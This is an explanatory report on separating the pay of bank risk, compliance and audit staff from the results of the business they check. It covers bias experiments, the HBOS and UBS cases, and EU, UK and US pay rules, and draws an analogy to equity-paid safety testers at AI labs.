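# Separating the pay of risk and control staff from business results, in banks and at AI labs

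## Why might a checker's pay bend the checker's judgement?

Banks have departments, called control functions, that check the work of other employees. Risk managers estimate and limit the losses the bank could suffer, compliance officers look for breaches of law and policy, and internal auditors test whether the other controls work. After the 2008 financial crisis, banking rules came to require that these staff be paid independently of the business areas they check. Safety testers hold a comparable position at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They run and interpret tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and advise on whether a model should be released to the public. Labs commonly pay these testers partly in shares of the company whose product they judge. Whether the banking rule would help at AI labs depends on how pay affects a checker's judgement.

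### A trade and a test

Suppose a risk officer must approve or refuse a trade on which the trading desk expects to make $10 million. The officer earns fixed pay, a salary that the bank sets in advance, and variable pay, a bonus that depends on performance. The bonus comes from the trading desk's bonus pool. If a tenth of the desk's profit goes into the pool and the officer gets 1% of the pool, approving the trade should add $10,000 to the officer's bonus this year, while refusing it adds nothing. If the trade loses money three years later, the bank bears the loss.

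Suppose a safety tester at a frontier lab gets unclear results from a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. The model completed some steps and failed others, but the failures may come from how the testers asked the questions rather than from the model's limits. The lab will use the tester's interpretation to help decide whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model. Part of the tester's pay is equity, meaning company shares or rights to them, which vests (becomes the tester's own) in stages. If the tester has $1 million in vested and unvested equity, and a cautious interpretation leads to a delay that lowers the company's value by 2%, the tester loses $20,000.

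The figures are invented, but they show where the two cases differ. If the bank stops paying the officer from the desk's pool and gives the officer bank shares instead, the officer's personal stake in the trade almost disappears. Only the firm-wide link remains, which is the part of a checker's pay or wealth that depends on the results or value of the whole company. A profit of $10 million adds 0.01% to the value of a $100 billion bank, or $10 to a holding of $100,000. Scott Alvarez, then general counsel of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in *Incentive compensation* (2010) that shares may do little to align mid- and lower-level bank staff with the firm, because such staff may doubt that their decisions have much effect on its stock price. He was discussing shares as a motive for prudence, but the same doubt would also weaken any motive to be careless. At a lab, where one model may account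 for much of the company's value, a tester has less reason to doubt that their decisions affect that value.

### Leniency, pressure and honest error

Pay can reach judgement by at least three routes, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest explanation is deliberate leniency. The officer sees that the trade is too risky, wants the $10,000 and signs anyway. Somebody who weighs the money this way will also respond if the amounts change, so a smaller bonus or a larger penalty should help. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a paper on the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest, describes a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues in which advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for clients, who earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the client guessed high. These advisers gave inflated estimates, and their clients substantially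 overestimated the value of the coins. That result alone does not show whether the advisers knew they were exaggerating.

Pressure works even on a checker who has read the evidence correctly and is not trying to profit. If the head of trading sets a risk officer's bonus, or has a say in it, refusing a trade in March can reduce the officer's bonus in December. The officer's opinion of the trade stays the same, but the officer states it less plainly and gives in sooner when the trading desk asks again. Paying the bonus from outside the desk's pool does not help if the head of trading still decides its size.

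Unconscious bias is harder to address. The checker wants the right answer and believes they have reached it, but has weighed the evidence unevenly. Ambiguous evidence leaves room for this. A tester who hopes to find the model safe may search an alarming result for flaws but accept a reassuring one without the same scrutiny, and each choice can look defensible on its own. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Penalties do little to prevent this kind of bias, because the checker does not realise they are doing anything wrong.

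### Experiments on judgement with a stake

Psychologists and economists have shown many times in the laboratory that people's judgement leans towards their own interests. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed studies in which people on opposite sides of a dispute disagreed about what would be fair, each side in its own favour. In one such experiment, undergraduates and law students played the parties to a lawsuit over a motor accident. Their predictions of what the claim was worth and their views of a fair settlement both favoured their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted failure to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information, and a checker could evaluate an ambiguous safety test in the same way.

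Later experiments came closer to a paid checker's work. The magazine CFO reported that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had students act as auditors in a simulated sale of a company. Those who represented the seller valued the company 30% higher than other groups did, even though the researchers had offered a reward for accuracy.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the fullest test of this kind. Its 112 participants worked in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them, and all received the same file on a company up for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then wrote down private valuations that only the experimenter would see. They were asked to be as impartial as they could, and each earned an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimate from a panel of eight professors.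 Even with this reason to be accurate and no client to please, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents had some idea that this was happening, but badly underestimated the effect. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but the valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

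This experiment doesn't straightforwardly show that pay bends judgement, because the way the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some got a flat $9, others got $3 plus a payment that rose as the sale price moved in their client's favour, and the rest got $3 plus whatever the client chose to award them afterwards, up to $10. In a follow-up experiment all the agents worked for a flat fee, and sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million, against $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Moore and colleagues concluded that being answerable to one side had influenced private beliefs more than money had. If that carries over to a lab, a tester with no shares would still lean towards release after months of work alongside the people who built the model.

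However, the result does not rule out an effect of pay. The 56 agents were spread over six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also only a few dollars. A stake worth a year's salary may affect people quite differently, and may be part of what makes employees feel that the company's side is their own.

The participants in these sales were mostly in their twenties and had answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, so professionals might do better. The same paper reports an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved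 its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but the instructions differed only in who had hired the auditor, and the case was hypothetical. The auditors were also on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

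### What investigators found at the banks

Investigators of the 2008 crisis found some evidence of all three routes, but they could rarely separate the effects of pay from those of other failures. The broadest account is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), a report by supervisors from seven countries based on interviews and self-assessments at large financial firms. They found that the people who brought in revenue clearly had more stature and influence than risk and control staff, and that pay plans conflicted with the firms' own control objectives.

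HBOS, a British bank that failed in October 2008, closely resembled the case of the officer and the trading desk. Each of its divisions had its own risk staff. According to the FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official account by Britain's two main financial regulators, these staff became too close to their division's performance objectives, and their pay followed the division's performance. The regulators concluded only that the staff's objectivity "could have been compromised".

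The caution is sensible, because some of the same staff did object. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), a public censure of the HBOS company that ran the corporate lending division, records that the division's risk function and the bank's auditors both warned that provisions, the sums set aside for bad loans, were optimistic, but the bank disregarded them. After Lloyds took over HBOS, it raised the losses recognised on these loans from £3.3 billion to about £7 billion, partly because it judged the risks more conservatively and partly because the economy had worsened. In a number of large deals, the unit that sold parts of the loans to other lenders warned that it might be unable to do so on the proposed terms, but those in charge approved the deals anyway. Separating these people's pay from the division's results would not have helped much, since they had already raised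 their concerns and lacked the authority to have them acted on.

The central risk department, Group Risk, sat outside the divisions, but it also had problems, and these could arise without anyone changing a bonus. Jo Dawson, its first director, told a parliamentary commission that it had influence but no right of veto. Angela Smith, a former head of financial and operational risk, described pressure on the central staff to agree a position with the divisions before the non-executive directors saw it. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports evidence from Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk, that people who did checking work met with threatening and unpleasant behaviour. Moore was in dispute with the bank over his removal, and Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* notes that the accounting firm KPMG did not attribute the removal to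 excessive rigour. But according to the same article, the regulator found in December 2004 that Group Risk still lacked the necessary influence over the business.

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, much of it on securities backed by American mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports no evidence that risk control staff had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it. Internal reports were optimistic until the middle of 2007, and the people who built up the positions relied on top credit ratings, hedges and the supposed strength of the bank's own risk controls. UBS's report to its shareholders, as summarised in Lanka Business Online's *UBS explains huge subprime losses*, faulted the market risk team for not sufficiently challenging the desk that dealt in these securities, and said that pay at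 the bank gave people too little incentive to protect it in the long term.

Unconscious bias would look like this from the outside, but so would an ordinary mistake. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission pointed out that nearly every other firm in the market had misjudged the same risks, and that the supervisory authorities had also failed to see them in time. Supervisors made this mistake even though they had no UBS bonuses to protect. The case counts against deliberate leniency, but it cannot show how much of the remaining error came from pay.

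### Too much at stake, or too little pay

In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of financial authorities, responded with standards for pay at large financial firms. Its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) call for control staff's pay to be independent of the business areas they oversee and in keeping with their key role in the firm. The commentary gives a reason for each requirement.

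Control staff become less independent if their pay depends heavily on short-term measures. The problem is worse because risk staff help produce the measures of risk and profit that banks use to set everyone else's bonuses. An officer whose own bonus depends on those measures has a reason to make the results look better than they are.

The Financial Stability Forum also warned that if control staff are paid too little, their quality may fall short of their tasks and their authority may suffer. The internal audit department at HBOS is an example of a weak checking function. A 2007 review by the accounting firm PwC, cited by the FCA and PRA, found that the department had 9% fewer staff than was usual and that 68% held a relevant professional qualification, against more than 80% in leading audit departments. Employees did not see the department as part of a normal career at the bank, which made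 it harder to attract and keep good people. PwC attributed this to the department's standing and career prospects, but low pay would have a similar effect.

A reform aimed at only one of these dangers can make the other worse. If a bank takes away its risk officers' bonuses without raising their salaries, it removes a conflict of interest but gives its best risk officers a reason to apply for jobs on the trading desk. A lab that stopped granting shares to its safety testers, without offering other pay instead, would give them the same reason to move to the teams that build the models.

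## What do banking rules require for the pay of risk, compliance and audit staff?

EU and UK rules let a bank pay a risk officer a bonus, but the bonus may not depend on the profits of the desk the officer checks. US guidance gives banks more discretion. All of these texts follow an idea that the Financial Stability Forum stated in one sentence in April 2009, but they differ in how much detail they add and whether they are legally binding.

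### The international principles

That sentence, Principle 3, also requires financial and risk control staff to be independent and to have appropriate authority. According to the commentary, boards before the crisis paid attention to the pay of the most senior executives and left everyone else's to management. Human resources departments were often formally in charge of the bonus system but had little real power, so bonuses depended heavily on negotiations between senior managers and the heads of business units.

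The Forum therefore added that people in front-line business areas should have no influence over control staff's pay. This covers both who sets the bonus and how the bank calculates it.

The commentary also describes disputes where this independence matters. Some financial products have no market price, so the bank records a profit based on a model, which the traders who manage the products may influence. The bank may also count revenue it expects in later years as profit for the current year, which raises this year's bonuses. If the control staff who should challenge these figures give way, the traders receive bonuses for profits that may never arrive.

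The Forum became the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, and that September the FSB (2009) published more specific *Implementation Standards*. For risk and compliance employees, the standards recommend that banks set pay independently of other business areas and make it high enough to attract qualified and experienced people. They also recommend basing performance measures "principally" on the objectives of the employees' own function. The passage does not mention internal audit.

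The standards also call for a board remuneration committee to oversee the pay system. It should work closely with the board's risk committee and arrange a yearly pay review that is independent of management. The bank then sends the review to its supervisor or publishes it.

The standards are hard to reconcile with each other for the most senior control staff. They recommend that senior executives, and others whose actions materially affect the bank's risks, receive a substantial part of their pay as variable pay, based on individual, business-unit and firm-wide results. A chief risk officer is both a senior executive and a member of the risk function, and the standards do not specify whether the recommendation for executives or the one for risk staff takes priority. Later European guidance favored mostly fixed pay.

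Neither the principles nor the standards bind banks directly, so national authorities had to put them into effect. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the principles in London in April 2009 and the standards in Pittsburgh that September (FSB, 2009). The Forum had argued that voluntary reform would not last because banks compete for the same staff, and a bank that changed its pay alone would come under pressure to match its rivals again.

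### The EU directive

The EU made the principle law through its Capital Requirements Directive. Member states must write the directive's requirements into national law, which then binds the banks. The relevant provision is *Article 92 Remuneration policies*, described here in the wording in force at the end of 2020. It covers staff whose work has a material impact on the bank's risk profile, always including managers responsible for control functions. Banks apply it in a way that suits their size and complexity.

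Article 92(2)(e) requires control staff to have appropriate authority and to be independent of the business units they oversee. They must be paid according to how well they meet the objectives of their own functions, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". At HBOS, the divisions' risk staff would have failed the pay requirement, while the central risk department would have had more trouble meeting the authority requirement.

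The article does not list acceptable objectives, and a poor choice could bring back the bias that the rule is meant to remove. If a bank rewards a risk officer for approving trades quickly, the officer has a reason to let doubtful trades through, even though the objective has nothing to do with profit. If it rewards the number of refusals, the officer gains by refusing sound trades. A bank can avoid both problems by assessing the quality of the officer's reasoning, but the officer's independence then depends partly on who makes the assessment.

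Another paragraph of Article 92 makes bonuses for control staff harder to justify. Fixed pay should mainly reflect experience and responsibility, while variable pay should reflect sustainable, risk-adjusted performance and work beyond the job description. A trader can point to extra profit, but when a risk officer refuses a dangerous trade, nobody sees the loss that was prevented, and refusing it was only what the job requires.

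Article 92(2)(f) requires the remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior officers in risk management and compliance. If the bank has no such committee, the management body must do this in its supervisory function, meaning the directors when they oversee the bank's managers. Without this rule, the chief executive could decide the chief risk officer's bonus. Because the chief executive answers for the results of every business area, the chief risk officer would then face the same pressure that a trading head can put on a more junior officer. Like the 2009 standards, the provision does not name the head of internal audit.

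### The European Banking Authority's guidelines

The directive does not specify how large a control officer's bonus may be or what may count towards it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking agency, covers both in guidelines that apply from 31 December 2021 (EBA, *EBA publishes its final revised Guidelines on sound remuneration policies*, 2021). The guidelines are not law, but banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow them, and a supervisor that decides not to must give its reasons. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, for example, announced in a January 2022 circular that it would apply them (Elvinger Hoss Prussen, *CSSF Adopts EBA Guidelines On Sound Remuneration*, 2022).

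Paragraph 196 recommends that banks make the pay of control staff predominantly fixed, because of the nature of their responsibilities, but it gives no percentage. A bank that paid its compliance officers 60% in salary and 40% in bonus could argue that it complied, and so could a bank that paid control staff no bonuses.

If control staff receive variable pay, paragraph 232 requires the bank to assess their performance and set the amount separately from the business units they control. The guidelines also apply this separation to the results of business decisions the control function took part in, such as approving new products. Suppose a bank's risk department reviews a plan for a new type of loan and agrees to it after insisting on a lower limit for each customer. If the loan sells well, the risk staff can fairly claim that their changes helped. The bank must still leave the profits out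 of their bonuses, because staff who expected a share would have a reason to approve the next product too. Of the provisions on control staff, this one is closest to the situation of a tester who advises on the release of an AI model.

Paragraph 233 recommends that bonuses for control staff depend mainly on control objectives, although the bank's overall results can also count to some extent. It also advises banks to consider a significantly lower ratio of variable to fixed pay for control staff than for the business units they control.

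A lower ratio of bonus to salary costs the bank money if it wants to keep good control staff. A trader with a salary of €200,000 and a maximum bonus of 100% of salary can earn up to €400,000. A risk officer with a maximum bonus of 40% would need a salary of about €286,000 to reach the same total, and the bank would owe that salary in bad years as well as good ones. If the bank lowers the ratio without raising the salary, it risks underpaying control staff, which is the problem the Forum warned about.

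Paragraph 234 also applies the principles for control staff's pay to a chief risk officer who sits on the management body. Such an officer helps to run the whole bank and could otherwise expect the same kind of bonus as the other executives.

The guidelines are strictest about members of the supervisory board, who oversee the executives. Under paragraphs 192 to 194, these members should receive only fixed pay, and the bank should not give them incentives that depend on its own performance. In exceptional cases a bank may award them variable pay, but it must tie the award closely to their oversight and control tasks. If it pays the award in shares or similar instruments, it should protect the members' independence, for example by making them keep the shares until their term ends. A risk officer, by contrast, can still receive a bonus that depends partly on the whole bank's results.

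### How the UK and US rules compare

The UK wrote its rules while it was still an EU member, and they are very similar to the EU's. Rule 8.1 of *Control Functions*, in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (one of Britain's two main financial regulators), has applied since July 2015. It repeats the directive's requirements on independence, authority and function-based objectives. It adds, from the 2009 standards, that firms must pay control staff enough to attract qualified and experienced people. Rule 8.2 gives the remuneration committee direct oversight of the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Both rules are binding on the firms they cover, but neither requires pay to be mostly fixed. In the EU, that provision also comes from the guidelines rather than the directive.

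In June 2010, the Federal Reserve and three other US banking agencies issued guidance rather than a regulation. The *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies* states that control staff's incentive pay should not be "based substantially on" the financial performance of the units they review. Performance measures should be based primarily on the objectives of the staff's own functions, such as adherence to internal controls. Pay should also be high enough to attract and keep qualified people.

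An EU or UK bank cannot base any part of a control officer's bonus on the performance of the business unit the officer checks. The US guidance discourages only bonuses based "substantially" on that performance, so a US bank could let the unit's profit decide a small part of the bonus and argue that it had followed the guidance.

In other respects the US agencies explained the problem more fully than the European texts do. They expected risk managers to help design the bank's pay system, for instance by approving the risk measures that reduce a trader's bonus. This gives traders a reason to put pressure on risk managers, which the agencies cited as a reason to hire control staff with enough skill and experience to withstand it. If the pressure succeeds, it distorts both bonuses and the bank's estimate of its own risk, because the bank uses the same measures for both.

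The agencies also doubted that serving shareholders' interests would make employees careful enough. Deposit insurance and access to central bank lending protect banks from some of the consequences of their risks. Shareholders may therefore accept more risk than is safe for the bank, and a risk officer acting in their interests could approve too much of it.

Guidance does not bind a bank in the way a regulation does, but a supervisor may take enforcement action if a bank's pay arrangements, or its controls over them, threaten its safety and soundness, particularly when the bank is slow to correct the problem. The agencies said in the Federal Register (2010) that they use guidance to identify practices they would consider unsafe or unsound. The supervisor must therefore show that the pay arrangement endangers the bank, whereas under the UK rule, paying a risk officer out of the trading desk's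 profits is a breach in itself.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Bank Regulation* (2025) that regulators examined executive pay at 15 of 21 large banks between 2017 and 2022. They raised ten formal concerns about pay at eight institutions. The examinations dealt with executives, so the figures do not show how often regulators found fault with the pay of ordinary control staff.

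### One bonus from start to finish

Suppose the risk officer who must approve or refuse a trade works at a large bank in the EU and heads the team that checks the trading desk. The trade should earn €10 million. The officer's salary is €200,000. The bank limits bonuses to 40% of salary for control staff and 100% for the desk's traders, so the officer can earn a bonus of up to €80,000.

The officer's bonus comes from a pool for control staff. After the year ends, the board decides how much the whole bank can afford to pay in bonuses, given its capital and the risks it has taken. It sets aside a sum for the control functions before dividing the rest among the business units. The European rules do not require a separate pool, but having one makes it easier for the bank to show that the desk's profit did not affect the officer's bonus.

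The bank set the criteria at the start of the year, together with the weight of each.

| What the bank assesses | Share of the maximum bonus | Score | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of trade reviews, judged by a second reviewer | 40% | 90% | €28,800 |
| Finding breaches of trading limits and reporting them in time | 30% | 100% | €24,000 |
| Correcting weaknesses that internal audit found in the team's work | 20% | 50% | €8,000 |
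| Results of the whole bank | 10% | 60% | €4,800 |
| Total | 100% | | €65,600 |

The chief risk officer scores the first three items and proposes the total. The head of trading has no part in this. Because the officer being scored holds a senior position in risk management, the remuneration committee then reviews the proposal and the reasons for it. The committee should question a low score in a year when that officer refused several large trades.

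When this officer's bonus came from the trading desk's pool, approving the trade was worth $10,000. Now the trade can affect the bonus only through the last item. If the bank earns €5 billion a year, an extra €10 million raises its profit by 0.2%. If the €4,800 rose by the same percentage, the officer would get about €10 more, so refusing the trade would barely reduce this year's bonus.

Suppose the officer also sat on the committee that approved a new product, which went on to earn €30 million. Under paragraph 232, the bank cannot count that profit in the first three items. If the product loses money instead, the bank may want to re-examine how carefully the officer reviewed it. It would be fair to judge the review by what the officer could have known at the time, since a careful reviewer will sometimes approve a product that fails.

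A US bank could instead base the last item, with its 10% weight, on the trading desk's profit. A very good year for the desk might then raise the score on that item from 50% to 100%, which would add $4,000 to the officer's bonus, assuming the same salary and limit in dollars. An EU bank could not do this, and a US supervisor might object, depending on how the supervisor interprets "substantially".

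The bank defers 40% of the €65,600 bonus, or €26,240. It pays this part over the next four years and can still reduce it if problems come to light. The bank pays at least half of the whole bonus in shares or similar instruments, which gives the officer a stake in the bank as a whole.

The quality score is the weak point in this procedure because it carries the largest weight and depends most on personal judgement. The head of trading cannot set the score but can complain to the chief executive that the officer is obstructive, and the chief executive can repeat the complaint to the chief risk officer. If the score fell from 90% to 60%, the officer would lose €9,600, almost as much as the officer stood to gain under the old arrangement.

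### What applies in late 2026

The UK loosened its general rules on bankers' bonuses in October 2025. The overview of changes in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) lists no change to the rule on control staff. The reform still affects some control staff, because heads of control functions can also fall under the general rules for people who have a material impact on a bank's risks.

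Under the general rules, some senior managers had to wait up to seven years for the last part of a bonus. The minimum period is now four years for everyone covered. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority defended the shorter period with its own analysis of recent cases, in which 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years and fewer than half within three. The reform changes how soon a head of risk receives a bonus, but not the criteria for earning it.

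The UK regulators also expect that the reform's looser deferral rules could encourage banks to award a larger share of pay as bonuses, which they regard as an advantage because bonuses can fall when things go wrong. That reasoning suits traders, who take the risks. If banks also shifted risk officers' pay towards bonuses, they would move away from the mostly fixed pay that the European guidelines recommend.

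The 2010 guidance is still in use in the United States. In February 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was renewing its paperwork requirements under the guidance, according to PolicyRisk's *OCC Renews Guidance Collection on Fair Bank Incentive Compensation Policies* (2026). The OCC estimated that these requirements apply to 1,010 institutions, 36 of them large banks.

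However, the guidance may have become harder to enforce. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have raised the threshold for formally criticising a bank. Their new rule, which PolicyRisk dates from 2 November 2026, directs supervisors towards large financial risks and away from minor procedural failings. Examiners at these two agencies could now find it difficult to formally criticise a bank that ties part of a compliance officer's bonus to a desk's revenue but has not yet suffered any loss.

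A binding US rule on bonuses is 15 years overdue. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the crisis, required six agencies to issue joint regulations or guidelines on incentive pay by April 2011. The agencies proposed a rule that month, received more than 10,000 comments, and proposed a different version in 2016 (Davis Polk, 2024). Four of them, including the OCC (2024), tried again in May 2024 with a proposal that revived the 2016 text for institutions with at least $1 billion in assets (ABA Banking Journal, *Some banking agencies seek to once again place restrictions on incentive compensation*, 2024). The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join, and Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, said the proposal would not advance without them.

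The planned rule has not advanced since. In 2025 it moved from the short-term to the long-term regulatory agenda, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). The SEC told the GAO in December 2025 that it could not act alone, and the Federal Reserve had nothing new to report in March 2026. The agencies' leaders disagree about whether to set general principles or impose specific, stricter requirements. Banks and other commenters were similarly divided over the 2010 guidance. Many welcomed its flexibility, several found it too vague to be useful, and others wanted firm limits on pay.

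The EU appears to have left its pay guidelines in place. The European Banking Authority's (EBA's) more recent draft guidelines on internal governance still refer to them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EBA consults on Guidelines on internal governance under CRD6 and DORA*. In February 2026 the EBA also began consulting on how banks should assess whether the heads of control functions are suitable for their posts (*The EBA and ESMA launch a consultation on the revised suitability assessment*, 2026).

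The larger recent change concerns control staff's authority and job security. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) amended the Capital Requirements Directive, and member states had to begin applying most of the changes on 11 January 2026. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires control functions to be independent of senior management and able to take their concerns directly to the directors who supervise senior management. A bank may not remove the head of a control function without those directors' prior approval.

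This protection may matter more to a head of risk than the bonus rules do. The officer in the example could lose at most €80,000 in bonus for one year, but dismissal would also end a salary of €200,000. However, the bank needs prior approval only to remove the heads of the control functions. The officer leads a team within the risk department, so the requirement would not stop the bank from removing that officer without asking the directors.

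## How separate from the bank's results is control staff's pay in practice?

Under the EU rules, the pay of the risk officer who checks the trading desk doesn't depend on the desk's profits, but it still depends partly on the bank's. In the worked example, 10% of the officer's maximum bonus depended on the results of the whole bank, which paragraph 233 of the European guidelines permits. At least half of the bonus came in shares or similar instruments, as the general rules for staff who affect a bank's risks require.

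### What the Federal Reserve found at 25 banks

In late 2009 the Federal Reserve began a joint review of bonus practices at 25 large banking organisations. Sixteen were American, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, and nine were the US operations of foreign banks such as UBS and Deutsche Bank. Each organisation had to develop its own practices, and supervisors told it where these fell short. The Federal Reserve Board's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011), published sixteen months after the US agencies issued their guidance, reports the results.

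The banks had already done much of the work needed to separate control staff's pay from business results. They usually judged these employees on the quality of their oversight, not on the profits of the business line they oversaw. Where a line's results still affected control staff's bonuses, banks moved the staff out of that line's bonus plan or set up a separate pool for them.

A separate bonus pool removes an incentive that better performance measures leave in place. Suppose a bank scores its risk officers only on the quality of their reviews but pays their bonuses from the trading desk's pool. If the desk has a bad year and the pool shrinks by half, an officer with a perfect score may still lose half the bonus, so the officer has a reason to want the desk to do well.

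At some banks, junior control staff who worked inside a business line still received their bonuses from that line's pool. The Federal Reserve accepted this if their tasks were unrelated to risk-taking decisions and nobody used their work to decide bonuses. An employee who keeps training records might meet these conditions, but an analyst who calculates a trading desk's daily losses would not, because those figures affect both the desk's risks and the traders' bonuses.

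Some banks also based every employee's bonus partly on comments from colleagues, collected in 360-degree reviews. Traders could then influence a risk officer's bonus even though that bonus had no formal link to the traders' profits. At many banks, control staff also contributed to the reviews of business employees, for instance by reporting breaches of policy or rating an employee's awareness of risk. Where a bank does both, a trader and a risk officer each have some influence over the other's bonus, which gives them a reason to review each other generously.

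Managers at some banks could also adjust control staff's bonuses at their own discretion. To address both problems, the Federal Reserve called for clear policies, written reasons for individual adjustments, and checks by internal audit. Written reasons make an unusual cut easier to notice, but they help less against a comment that a risk officer is "slow" or "hard to work with", which may be fair criticism or revenge for a refused trade. Internal auditors may also find it hard to object if their own bonuses depend on the same kind of reviews.

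The Federal Reserve was much less worried about bonuses that depend on the results of the whole bank. It judged that in most cases a control decision has too little connection with firm-wide performance to create a significant conflict of interest. The supervisors based this opinion on confidential information from the banks and published no figures to support it.

### What a verdict costs the person who gives it

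Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on that opinion. A checker's gain or loss from their own verdict is:

amount of pay or wealth tied to the firm × percentage change in the firm's value that the verdict causes

Suppose the EU risk officer receives the same €65,600 bonus every year, half of it in shares. The deferred shares vest in four equal yearly instalments, and the officer must keep the other shares for a year before selling them. If the share price is steady, the officer always holds about €52,000 in shares that cannot yet be sold. If we round this to €50,000, a verdict that lowers the bank's value by 0.1% costs the officer €50.

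Few verdicts by control staff change a bank's value by even 0.1%. At a bank worth €50 billion, that would be €50 million, or five times the expected profit on the trade in the earlier example.

The amounts are much larger for a senior checker whose verdict concerns the whole bank. The figures below are invented.

| Verdict | Shares held | Fall in the bank's value | Loss to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
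| Team head refuses a €10 million trade | €50,000 | 0.02% | €10 |
| Team head refuses a deal worth €50 million | €50,000 | 0.1% | €50 |
| Chief risk officer insists on far larger provisions for bad loans | €2 million | 5% | €100,000 |

The last row is plausible, since Lloyds roughly doubled the recognised losses on HBOS's corporate loans after taking the bank over. A senior checker who had demanded anything close to that before the bank failed would have been judging HBOS as a whole. The Federal Reserve's view covers "most cases", and a judgment that large could easily be an exception.

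The formula assumes that the officer's verdict decides whether the trade goes ahead. If a committee would have refused the trade anyway, the officer's opinion has no effect and costs nothing. The fall in value is the difference between what the bank is worth after this verdict and what it would have been worth after the opposite one, which nobody can observe directly. The formula also assumes that the market learns of the effect before the officer can sell, and that the officer holds ordinary shares. An option to buy shares at a fixed price can gain or lose a much larger percentage than the shares themselves.

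It also leaves out a verdict's effects on the officer's career, which at a bank will often matter more than the shares. Suppose colleagues' reviews determine a fifth of the officer's maximum bonus of €80,000. Hostile reviews from the trading desk could then cost the officer up to €16,000, 320 times the €50 loss on the shares. For most control staff, the Federal Reserve was probably right to worry more about colleagues' comments than about the bank's results.

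### Why regulators want risk officers to hold shares

Regulators left the firm-wide link in place partly because they wanted it. If a loan goes bad three years after it was approved, an employee who was paid in cash a month after the approval has little to lose, while one with deferred shares still owns part of the bank and can have the award cut. Deferred shares therefore give senior staff a reason to care about the bank's long-term health, and the chief risk officer is one of the people for whom this matters most.

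However, shares may do little to make more junior staff prudent, as Alvarez told Congress. Suppose the €10 million trade also has a one-in-five chance of causing a €200 million loss in three years. On average, approving it would cost the bank €30 million, or 0.06% of its value. The team head with €50,000 in shares would expect to lose €30 by approving the trade. That is a reason to reject it, but the amount is too small to make anyone a more careful risk officer.

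The aims of prudence and independence conflict mainly for senior staff, whose shareholdings are large enough to matter. A chief risk officer with €2 million in the bank's shares might suspect that its loans are worth much less than it reports. Saying so would lower the share price now. If the losses will come out within a year or two anyway, keeping quiet does not save the officer's money, and speaking early may limit the damage. But if the losses are likely to stay hidden until the shares have vested, silence lets the officer sell at the higher price.

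Whether the shares encourage honesty therefore depends on how long the officer must hold them and how long bad news takes to emerge. By the Prudential Regulation Authority's figures, about three in ten bad outcomes would come to light only after the UK's four-year minimum deferral period ends. As the US agencies pointed out in 2010, shareholders may also accept more risk than is safe for the bank, so a chief risk officer who thinks like one may still be too lenient.

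A risk officer who felt compromised by the shares might try to hedge them, for example by buying a contract that pays €1 for every €1 the shares fall. The officer would then lose nothing by reporting bad news. Paragraphs 177 to 182 of the European guidelines ban such hedging, because a trader who could insure a deferred bonus would no longer have a stake in later losses.

The ban on hedging makes good sense for traders, but as a side effect it stops control staff from using the simplest way to remove their financial stake in their own verdicts. A risk officer covered by these rules may have to take part of the bonus in the bank's shares, wait years to sell them, and promise not to offset the risk in the meantime. Supervisory board members on fixed pay do not have this problem.

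### What the European pay figures show

The newest European figures cover only the best-paid staff. The EBA's *High earners Dashboard* (2026) counts everyone in the European Economic Area who earned €1 million or more in 2024 at banks, or at investment firms under the same pay rules. Of these 2,266 people, 904 worked in investment banking, 262 in retail banking and 53 in independent control functions. Another 288 people earned at least €1 million at investment firms under separate pay rules, none in a control function.

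Control staff made up about 2% of the bank high earners, while investment bankers made up 40%. The count does not include the total number of people in each function, so it does not show how much less a typical control employee earns than a typical investment banker. But it fits the Financial Stability Forum's concern that low pay could weaken control staff's authority. A head of compliance who refuses an investment banker's deal will often be paid much less than that banker.

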